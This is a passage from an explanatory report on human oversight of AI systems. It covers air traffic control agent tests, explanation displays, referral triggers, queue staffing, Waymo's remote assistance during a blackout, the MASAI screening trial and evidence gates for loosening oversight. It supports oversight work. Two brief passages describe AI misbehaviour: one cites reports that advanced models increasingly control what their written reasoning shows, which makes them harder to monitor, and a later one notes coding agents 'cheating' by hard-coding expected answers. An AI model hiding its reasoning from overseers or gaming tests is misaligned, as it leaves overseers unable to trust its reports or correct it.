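Anticipating is the hard part, as tests of two agents from Project Bluebird show. The project is a British partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while the other, Falcon, searches for efficient joint plans for many aircraft. In January 2025, instructors from NATS's training college watched each agent control a simulated sector in three half-hour exercises and graded it much as they would a trainee.

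When Hawk took the test again in August 2025, it passed on planning, controlling and coordination but still failed on safety. Falcon also failed on safety. It kept aircraft apart in every exercise, but in several situations it had not ensured that they would stay apart. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no further instructions follow. A display of the current distances between aircraft would not have revealed Falcon's errors. To catch these errors, a controller has to see what would happen if no further instructions were given.

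Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, studied how well controllers could judge the same two agents from a screen. After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose to show the agent's plan and the "relevant aircraft", meaning those that limit what the agent can safely do with a given flight. Falcon's plans appeared as lines on the radar display. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of the clearances it had already given. The controllers watched simulated traffic and said what they were thinking.

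Seeing which aircraft Hawk treated as relevant helped the controllers find its mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that difference, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups, which is a specific fault that a developer can correct.

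The controllers could not understand why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to follow, and one controller said that "it is a lot to interpret".

More transparency didn't always increase trust. Controllers became more negative about an agent when they saw it repeat a mistake, and Procter and colleagues note that people may distrust a safe and transparent agent if it falls short of professional standards. This is good for oversight because the displays gave controllers reasons for their doubts. The findings are preliminary and come from comments by people watching a simulation. They suggest what controllers look for but don't measure how many unsafe clearances controllers would catch while handling live traffic.

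### Detail for testing and detail for routine work

The complaint about Falcon raises the question of how much information to show operators. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) propose two displays for Agent Mallard, another agent that uses Project Bluebird's simulator.

| | Training and validation | Routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Every aircraft's path, with the changes the agent made to avoid conflicts | Proposed paths, with the points where the agent expects to issue clearances |
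| Reasons | The condition that triggers each action, and why the agent chose its solution | Only on request |
| Conflicts | A history that controllers can replay step by step | Alerts with suggested solutions |
| Clearances | The full sequence for each aircraft | Those ready for the controller to review and issue |

Kent and colleagues argue that the detailed display would put an unnecessary mental burden on controllers during routine work. This is a design judgement, and they have not yet tested either display with controllers. The comments about Falcon support it, but the experiment by Mercado and colleagues seems to contradict it, because workload didn't rise. The comments and the experiment are compatible if the burden depends on the amount of detail, since controllers may easily absorb the reasons for one recommendation but probably not the reasons for every aircraft in a busy sector.

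With the minimal display, however, a controller may be unable to tell whether a planned path would remain safe if the radio failed. Mallard's design already includes a simulation of 15 minutes without contact, so its designers could add a warning symbol to any pair of aircraft that would come too close. The symbol would take up little space and address the weakness that instructors found in Hawk and Falcon.

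Software teams face a similar choice. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners who use AI to write code. One estimated that checking the result by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described "operational explainability", which means that people can use logs, diagrams and similar tools to diagnose the software and reconstruct how it works when they need to, even if nobody has read every line.

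Operators wanted more explanation when the stakes were higher. Someone building a short-lived prototype might not need to understand individual lines of code, whereas someone changing the structure of a live database should understand every statement. One manager couldn't change parts of a system because he or she could no longer work out why they "are now where they are". One team had to discard a substantial feature and start again after AI-written changes had built up for months without enough review.

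This standard seems sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. There were only five interviews, and the person who described operational explainability is also one of the two authors. The standard also works only if the team keeps records from the beginning, because nobody can explain a past failure without them.

### What regulators ask for

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" differently, for explanations that reach users while they work. Its published guidance on machine learning, Issue 02 of its concept paper (2024), asks developers to:

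- present explanations clearly and unambiguously
- make them relevant, so that users can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate
- match the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise
- time them according to how urgent the situation is and what the user needs
- let users ask for more detail
- warn users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.

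A pilot with ten seconds to respond and an engineer investigating an incident the next day should therefore get different explanations of the same event. The requirements fit the two displays proposed for Mallard well, because the controller starts routine work with little detail and can ask for more. The requirements don't define what is "relevant" to each decision, so the developer has to work that out, using the method described here.

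CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one output, from global explanations, which cover how a system works in general. CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, says the right local explanation depends on the user's time and expertise and on what is at stake. A clerk approving a payment needs a local explanation, but someone who watches thousands of payments can't read one for each and relies more on a general understanding of where the system tends to fail. Training can supply much of that understanding before the shift begins.

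### When explanations increase reliance

Explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people worked with an AI on tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

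*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on hiring decisions with 1,403 students and human resources staff. Wrong AI advice led people to make worse decisions. Three of the experiments added heatmaps or charts to explain the advice, but these did little to help.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mercado and colleagues, whose participants rejected more bad plans when they saw the agent's reasoning. One likely reason is that those participants could compare the plan with other information, such as the commander's intent. The Bluebird controllers also knew enough about aircraft to see that a 12-knot difference didn't matter. Someone reading a heatmap on a job application has much less to check. An explanation probably helps most when it contains a claim the operator can check against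 other information, which is another reason to show the original evidence on the screen.

Another approach is to give operators evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this, GridOptions, which it calls the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. According to the paper, this approach reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the AI. The design seems promising for operators who have time to compare options, such as a power engineer with half an hour, but less suitable for a controller who must decide within half a minute.

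Whatever the design, a company should test whether operators reject more wrong outputs with the explanation than without it, and whether they still accept the right ones. CERRE lists understanding, satisfaction and trust among the possible measures of a good explanation. Satisfaction and trust are poor measures on their own, since both could rise as operators became complacent.

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text only partly explains the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the same institute, examines how AI systems may become harder to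 audit, monitor and investigate.

An operator can still learn something from written reasoning. If the invoice system writes that it ignored a mismatch in the bank details, the clerk should act on that. But there may be a mismatch even if the system doesn't mention one. The clerk's screen should therefore include the bank details and a record of what the system did, both from a source independent of the model's account.

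### When a mode is unavailable

The last step is to check whether the company can supply the information the operator needs. If it can't, the mode is unavailable, even if the law allows it and the costs look attractive.

*AI Application Operations* gives six levels of monitoring, from 0 to 5, which make this check easier. The last column of the table roughly matches these levels to the operating modes and isn't part of the original scale.

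| Level | What the organisation monitors | What this could support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Occasional checks, and manual dashboards of response times and availability | Full oversight, if operators get the evidence for each case from elsewhere |
| 2 | Central measurements, changes in the incoming data, and logs of inputs and predictions | Selective approval, because someone can audit the actions that nobody approved |
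| 3 | Automatic alerts, the accuracy of the system's confidence estimates, and inputs unlike those it learned from | Monitored operation, if alerts arrive before the last time to decide |
| 4 | Dashboards that add business results, fairness and compliance, with formal checks while the system runs | Exception handling only, if the data include audits of unflagged cases |
| 5 | Predictions of problems before they affect results | The same modes, with more time to respond |

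At levels 0 and 1, the invoice company would know only that its system was running and how fast. If the system started paying duplicate invoices, the dashboard would still look normal because the payments would go out on time. A clerk watching it would miss the error, so the system would not really be in monitored operation.

*AI Application Operations* recommends logging each input and prediction, along with the versions of the model and data, so that people can later compare predictions with what happened. Without these level 2 logs, the company couldn't tell whether a rise in errors began with a new model or a new supplier. It should therefore start keeping them under full oversight, well before it needs them for a mode with less oversight.

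A high level doesn't guarantee that a mode is available, because the scale describes the organisation's monitoring in general. A level 4 company may have one system with no useful logs. More automatic monitoring can also make a system harder to follow. If a system retrains itself whenever its data change, and nobody records why, the operator may see it behave differently each week without knowing the reason. *AI Application Operations* warns that automating such responses too early obscures who is accountable for them.

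Sometimes the obstacle is scattered information. Mussi and colleagues report that air traffic supervisors use information from several separate platforms to decide when to split a busy sector in two or merge two quiet ones. A supervisor under pressure may not find it all in time. A company in this position could make monitored operation possible by putting the data on one screen, without changing the AI.

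In other cases, such as PocketOS's nine-second deletion, nobody could respond in time whatever the display showed, so the company has to change the action or the operating mode instead of the monitoring.

Full oversight can be unavailable too. The invoice company's clerks can't tell whether goods arrived if they have no access to delivery records, so their approval does little to catch invoices for undelivered goods. The company would have to give them access or find another check before it could count their signatures as oversight.

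## Setting up exception handling

Under exception handling, the people who write the referral rules decide which cases an operator sees. Prove AI, which sells AI auditing software, argues that human judgement moves into the initial configuration of such a process. Staff usually choose thresholds that keep the queue manageable at launch, and afterwards nobody is responsible for them or has a reason to review them.

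### What triggers a referral

Five kinds of trigger are common, and each has its own weakness.

| Trigger | Example at the invoice company | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days | Any problem that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Low confidence | The system puts the chance that its decision is wrong above 1.5% | Errors that the system makes confidently |
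| Unfamiliar input | The invoice has a layout or language that the system hasn't handled before | A new kind of fraud in an ordinary-looking invoice |
| Disagreement between checks | The AI model approves the invoice, but the amount doesn't match the purchase order | Errors that both checks share |
| High-stakes action | The payment is above $5,000 | Small errors that add up |

A company will normally need several of these triggers. Confidence alone is a poor guide to unfamiliar cases, because a model can be very confident in a wrong answer when a case is unlike its training data. *AI Application Operations* therefore recommends that, where an application's value depends on people safely sorting the difficult cases, the model should either give calibrated uncertainty or abstain when the data change. A high-stakes trigger differs from the others because it sends a case to a person however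 confident the system is, which makes it a form of selective approval within exception handling.

The company should log which trigger caused each referral. If most referrals still come from the same few rules after the business has clearly changed, the rules may be catching a shrinking share of the problems. Prove AI suggests this as a low-effort warning sign, though it is weaker than checking the unflagged cases directly.

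### Choosing a confidence threshold

Researchers call the method behind the low-confidence trigger selective prediction. The system settles a case if its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases the system settles alone ÷ all cases

selective risk = errors among the cases it settles alone ÷ cases it settles alone

The invoice system settles 9,500 of 10,000 invoices without human review, so its coverage is 95%. It gets 60 of those wrong, a selective risk of 0.63%, compared with an error rate of 2% across all invoices. Flagging more invoices would lower the risk further, but with diminishing returns. The figures below are invented, apart from the second row, which matches the earlier example.

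| Invoices flagged each day | Errors among them | Errors left unflagged | Selective risk | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84 | 116 | 1.18% | 20 |
| 500 | 140 | 60 | 0.63% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 164 | 36 | 0.40% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 180 | 20 | 0.25% | 200 |

The company can work out where to stop from its costs. Referring an invoice is worthwhile when

p × d × c > r

where p is the probability that the system is wrong, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, c is the cost of an uncaught error and r is the cost of a review. A six-minute review costs $4, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors in front of them. If an uncaught error costs $300, the company should refer any invoice with more than about a 1.5% chance of being wrong. The last row of the table is close to that limit, because only 16 of the extra 1,000 invoices, or 1.6%, contain errors.

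This calculation needs a calibrated system, one whose probabilities match how often it is right. If the system assigns 99.9% confidence to a group of invoices and gets 3% of them wrong, the company would never refer them, although it should. A company with a poorly calibrated system can take a few thousand past invoices with known answers, sort them by confidence, and count the errors above each threshold. This only requires the system to give risky cases lower confidence than safe ones. The same test works for the confidence a language model gives in words or percentages, which should not be trusted without checking.

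In 2017, the computer scientists Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. The method guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2% while the model answered almost 60% of cases. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so the invoice company could not rely on it in the first month after buying a foreign competitor.

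A good average can also hide poor results for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2021 that letting a model abstain could improve its overall accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups of people. The company should therefore measure selective risk separately for groups such as small or foreign suppliers.

### What a referred case should contain

The clerk has to reconstruct the case from the referral, often within a few minutes. An invented one might look like this:

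| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for referral | The supplier's bank account changed yesterday, and the amount is three times the usual one |
| What has already happened | The system matched the invoice to an order and put the payment on hold. It hasn't contacted the supplier |
| Evidence | The invoice, the order, the delivery record, the old and new bank accounts, and the request to change them |
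| Options | Pay, reject, phone the supplier, or send to the fraud team |
| Deadline | Friday at noon, when the payment becomes late |
| Default if nobody answers | The payment stays on hold, and the head of accounts payable gets an alert |

The reason given for an exception should be specific. A clerk who sees only "low confidence" knows to look carefully but not where. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative approach to moderating Reddit comments. Several small models each judge a comment, and the system then explains to the moderator which models most influenced the result and what kind of rule the comment seems to break.

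The record of what has already happened also keeps the clerk from trusting a false confirmation. If the system had emailed the supplier at an address on a forged invoice, a confirmation from that address would be worthless, so the clerk would need to know where it came from.

The default is the hardest field to get right. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck should stay safe even if no remote specialist answers its request for help. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. At the invoice company, "pay if nobody answers by noon" would be a bad default, because the payments most likely to go through unread would be the ones the system had marked as suspicious.

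### Staffing the queue

The invoice system refers 500 invoices a day to clerks. Each takes six minutes to review, so the daily work takes 50 hours and requires seven clerks on eight-hour shifts. If the share of invoices referred rises from 5% to 15%, the company needs 19 clerks. Seven clerks can review only 560 invoices a day, so their backlog would grow by 940 every day.

Referrals also have to wait when there are enough clerks on average, because cases arrive unevenly. For one clerk, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely, queueing theory gives this estimate:

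average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the clerk's time spent on reviews. With six-minute reviews, the average wait is 24 minutes if the clerk is busy 80% of the time, 54 minutes at 90% and nearly two hours at 95%. A manager who sees a clerk idle for a tenth of the day and adds more work may therefore double the delay. Under the same assumptions, if seven clerks share one queue of 500 referrals, they are busy 89% of the time and a case waits about six minutes, compared with 50 minutes for a single clerk who is equally busy.

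The company should decide in advance what to do when referrals exceed capacity. It could call in more clerks, or slow the system down until they catch up. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more of them, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Loosening the threshold would also shorten the queue, but in the table above, cutting referrals from 500 to 200 would add 56 unflagged errors a day.

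### Alarm floods and the number of systems per person

Operators of refineries and chemical plants have dealt with too many alarms for decades. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The best-known guidance comes from EEMUA, a British association of industrial companies. Its publication 191 gives benchmarks for the average number of alarms per operator in steady operation:

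| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The American standard ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood.

These figures don't transfer directly to other work. An invoice clerk who takes six minutes over each review would have 72 minutes of work an hour if a referral arrived every five minutes. The guidance is useful for its method, which is to set a limit per person, measure the peaks as well as the average, and treat a breach as a fault in the alarm system. Floods tend to have a single cause. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and 900 invoices become "unfamiliar" overnight, a clerk should get one referral about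 the layout with the 900 invoices attached.

For systems that run continuously, such as vehicles, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula in 2003 for how many one person can attend to:

number of systems = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten of them. Missy Cummings and colleagues later counted the time systems spend waiting for the person along with interaction time, which lowers the number one person can look after. If each robot also waits for one minute, that number falls to five or six. Both estimates use averages and apply only if the robots don't all need help at once.

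### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, runs one of the largest exception-handling operations with public figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of February 17, 2026. This is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, but Waymo considers the ratio confidential and doesn't state one. The estimate is rough because some vehicles are parked and some agents deal with collisions.

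It may also be out of date. In February, Waymo provided just over 400,000 rides a week nationwide. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that it operated in 13 metropolitan areas by September. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts its rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week.

A car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and the next available agent with the right certification answers it, usually within seconds. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, the agent gets live and recorded views from the cameras and a 3D map of what the sensors detect. The agent needs the recording to see what happened before the request. Zoox's staff can also see the vehicle's next planned action.

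Waymo also wrote in its letter to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that it can reject the agent's advice. This makes a ratio of one agent to 43 cars plausible. If a request took an agent 30 seconds (an invented figure), the formula would allow 43 cars per agent as long as each car ran for 21 minutes between requests. If each car ran for only four and a half minutes between requests, the limit would fall to ten cars.

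On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they requested confirmation from a human agent and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

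Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The first signals failed around noon, requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

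KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency line. SFCTA says Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. A California law now requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

Waiting for an answer is a safe default for one car at a dark junction, but not for hundreds of cars on the same streets. Designers should therefore test a default by assuming that every system follows it at once. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the software treats each request as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the event an "operational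 management failure".

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert seems a clear improvement, because managers had little time to react between 5 p.m. and 5:55. Marking a region removes human checks in the conditions that prompted them. That is reasonable if the agents nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, and the cars did cross more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo keeps confidential how often agents' input changes a car's plan, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the checks provided.

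Quick answers can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, and its software asked a human agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the agent replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. The referral worked as designed, and the software could have rejected the answer but didn't. A single "No" to a question like this shouldn't be enough to let the car proceed if its cameras still detect the stop arms.

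Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies and found that practices vary widely across the industry. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, sees the San Francisco blackout as a reason to regulate remote assistance.

### Finding the errors that nobody referred

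Even when a queue is well run, reviewers can't learn from it which cases the system should have flagged but didn't, such as the invoice system's 60 unflagged errors a day. It is easy to check only the flagged cases by mistake. In its letter to Markey, Tesla describes random audits of its robotaxis' requests for help. These audits can show whether staff gave the right answer, but not whether a car should have sent a request and didn't.

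Outsiders sometimes find such errors. Before the January incident, Texas officials had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The invoice company can't count on outsiders, because a supplier who has been paid twice may not mention it.

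An audit sample can reveal unflagged errors, but only slowly. Suppose an experienced clerk checks 100 of the 9,500 unreviewed invoices each day, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − 60 ÷ 9,500)^100 ≈ 47%

On more than half of all days, then, the clerk would find nothing. A clean day says very little, since 100 correct invoices are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 285 unflagged errors a day. Results become useful only when the company adds them up:

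| Period | Invoices audited | Errors expected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 0.6 | 47% |
| 5 days | 500 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 20 days | 2,000 | 12.6 | Over 99.9% |

The estimate is still rough after 20 days. If the clerk had found 13 errors, the true number could plausibly be from about 33 to 106 a day. That is precise enough to reveal a large rise in errors but not a gradual one, so a company that needs to detect small changes has to audit more invoices or wait longer. It can also audit extra invoices from risky groups, such as those from new suppliers or those with confidence scores just above the threshold, as long as it keeps these results separate from the random sample or weights them properly.

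The figures assume that the auditor finds every error, which requires the same evidence and care as a real referral. At six minutes each, 100 audits take ten hours a day and add a fifth to the cost of review. Prove AI says companies skip this work because it takes up their most experienced staff, produces nothing new, and usually finds nothing, and when it does find something, it is that the rules have been wrong for a while. Prove AI has a product to sell, but the point is hard to dispute. It also cites a KPMG survey of about 1,000 senior finance leaders, in which only 29% formally tracked where AI adoption fails.

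Without an audit, managers can easily misread a fall in referrals from, say, 500 to 300 a day. The system may have improved, or invoices may have changed in ways that the triggers don't detect. In both cases the queue shrinks, and complaints stay flat until suppliers or accountants discover any errors. If the audit sample shows a stable or falling error rate among unflagged invoices, the improvement is probably real.

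### The MASAI trial

Breast screening offers much better evidence about using AI to allocate human attention. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women there, compared this double reading with a procedure in which an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

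A human read every scan in both groups, so MASAI didn't test the exception-handling-only mode. The AI's score decided whether a second radiologist would also read the scan.

The main measure of safety was interval cancer, which is cancer that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some of these cancers were visible on the scan and some grew later. Counting them is a slow way to check for missed cases. The trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval-cancer results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

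| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

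Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain that difference, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider the new procedure no worse if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. The trial is strong evidence that the procedure saved work without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that it missed fewer.

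The trial can't show whether radiologists found more cancers because the AI sent the hardest scans to two readers, because its marks drew their attention to the right place, or both. The result also comes from one country, one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists.

A clinic can't use MASAI to justify leaving low-scoring scans unread, because one radiologist still read those scans in the trial. If that radiologist found a cancer on a scan with a score of 4, the trial counted it as a success for AI-supported screening. Without the radiologist, the same cancer would have been an unflagged error. Researchers would need another trial in which nobody reads the low-scoring scans, and use interval cancers to identify what the AI missed.

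## Moving from one mode to the next

An organisation needs new evidence before it loosens its oversight of an AI system. Even after the MASAI trial, for example, a clinic would need new evidence before leaving low-risk scans unread. The organisation should first set an evidence gate, a condition that the system must meet before people check less of its work. It should state this condition before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen them can nearly always find a standard that the results meet.

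### Five steps and four gates

A new system should usually start in shadow mode, in which it runs on real cases but its outputs don't take effect. It can then move through the four operating modes. These are invented gates for the invoice company:

| Move | Evidence required | Who signs | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode to full oversight | On 3,000 randomly chosen invoices, the system makes no more errors than the clerks | Head of accounts payable | A new model version |
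| Full oversight to selective approval | Clerks check 3,000 small payments without seeing the system's answers and find none to a wrong account | Head of accounts payable and head of IT security | One payment to a wrong account, or one that skipped a required approval |
| Selective approval to monitored operation | In trials, clerks find and cancel wrong payments before the 5 p.m. deadline | Head of accounts payable and head of IT security | Alerts that reach clerks too late |
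| Monitored operation to exception handling only | The system flags at least 70% of its errors, and fewer than 1% of unflagged invoices are wrong | Finance director | 20 or more errors in 2,000 audited invoices, or a queue that clerks can't clear |

The first two gates mostly test the system, while the third tests the clerks and their tools. A company that measured only accuracy could move to monitored operation even though no one could cancel a payment in time.

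Each class of action should go through the gates separately, and some classes should stop before the final mode. For example, payments above $5,000 might stay under selective approval permanently. The people who sign off on a move to the next mode should be accountable for the resulting errors. The team that built the system should supply evidence but not approve its own work.

### How shadow mode works

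At the invoice company, shadow mode would have four parts:

1. The system processes real invoices as they arrive and records its decisions.
2. Clerks process the same invoices without seeing those decisions.
3. An experienced reviewer settles each disagreement from the original documents.
4. The reviewer also checks a random sample of the cases where both agreed, since both may be wrong.

The clerks would be doing this work anyway, so the main extra cost is the reviewer's time.

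Shadow mode can't show what the system's actions would have caused. If the system would have emailed a supplier a question, nobody knows what the supplier would have answered. This is a bigger problem for AI agents, whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Shadow mode also can't show how clerks behave once they see the system's suggestions, which is one reason to move to full oversight next.

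### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a system has an error rate of p, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

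| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day at that rate, in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. If one error turns up, it takes about 4,700 cases in total, and if two turn up, about 6,300.

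A gate that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. If the company tested 20,000 cases and allowed up to 12 errors, it could still show a rate below 0.1%, and the same system would pass about 79% of the time. The company has to choose the number of cases and the number of errors allowed before the test starts.

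The company also has to count every attempt. A system that gets 2% of cases wrong has a 13% chance of handling 100 cases without an error. If the company discards each failed run and tries again, the chance of at least one error-free run in three attempts is 35%, and with enough attempts the system is almost certain to pass.

The rule of three suits rare, serious errors, such as paying a fraudster. For ordinary errors, which the invoice system makes every day, the company should set a maximum error rate and check that the upper bound is below it. Suppose the company finds 13 errors in 2,000 unflagged invoices. The observed rate is 0.65%, but the upper bound is 1.03%, slightly above the 1% limit at the last gate, so the system fails. With 19 errors in 3,000 invoices, the observed rate is almost the same, but the upper bound falls to 0.93% and the system passes.

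### What makes the result invalid

A clean run is evidence only of how the system that produced it handles cases like those in the test. If the invoice company starts to accept handwritten bills from small builders, its clean run on 3,000 typed invoices is little evidence of how the system will handle the handwritten ones. The company should put the new kind of invoice back under full oversight and leave the other kinds in their current mode.

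A new model version resets the count for everything, because it can fail on cases that the old one handled well. The company can rerun old invoices through the new model as a first check, then run it in shadow mode while the old model stays in service. At 100 checks a day, 3,000 cases take 30 working days, and the supplier may release another version before then. A car-software architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues handles frequent releases by planning to collect evidence across the next four or five. That is reasonable if the releases behave alike, which the company would have to test.

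Hand-picked cases are a problem even when nobody means to cheat. A team might choose invoices that scan cleanly because they are easier to work with. Deliberately difficult cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but only a random sample of real cases can give an error rate for normal work. Test cases can also leak into a model's training data, as one of the software practitioners pointed out in the same interviews. Another wanted tests to check whether agents were "cheating", for example by writing code that just outputs the expected answers.

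The cases must also be independent. Suppose 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the system reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The company then has about 30 independent cases, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 10%.

A case should count toward moving to the next mode only once people can tell whether the decision was right. A duplicate payment may go unnoticed until the supplier's statement arrives at the end of the month, so a first week with no known errors is weaker evidence than it seems.

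### Why agreement with reviewers is weak evidence

Companies often measure how frequently reviewers agree with the AI. This works badly if reviewers see the AI's answer first, because they may follow it. Suppose the system gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong and clerks never reject a correct one. If the clerks catch 80% of the errors, they agree with the system 98.4% of the time. If they become careless and catch only 10%, agreement rises to 99.8%. A manager who watched only the agreement rate would conclude that the system was ready for less oversight, even though the clerks were now missing 180 of the 200 errors.

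The rule of three can include this weakness. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the upper bound becomes

3 ÷ (n × d)

If reviewers catch half of all errors, 3,000 approvals in a row rule out only error rates above 0.2%. Reviewers who approve everything catch no errors (d = 0), so their approvals give no information about the error rate, however many there are.

The company can reduce the problem by continuing part of shadow mode after full oversight begins. For example, clerks could decide a random 5% of invoices before seeing the system's answer. Those decisions would give a fairer estimate of the error rate.

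### A staged scheme for security operations

Few published schemes set out gates in detail. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) does so for AI that helps security analysts search company records for signs of an attack. The AI writes the search, and separate software, called a broker, checks it against the company's rules before running it.

| Stage | What the system may do | Main evidence | Decision |
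|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Offline review | Work on synthetic data | System design, data limits and search templates | Whether to fund a proof of concept |
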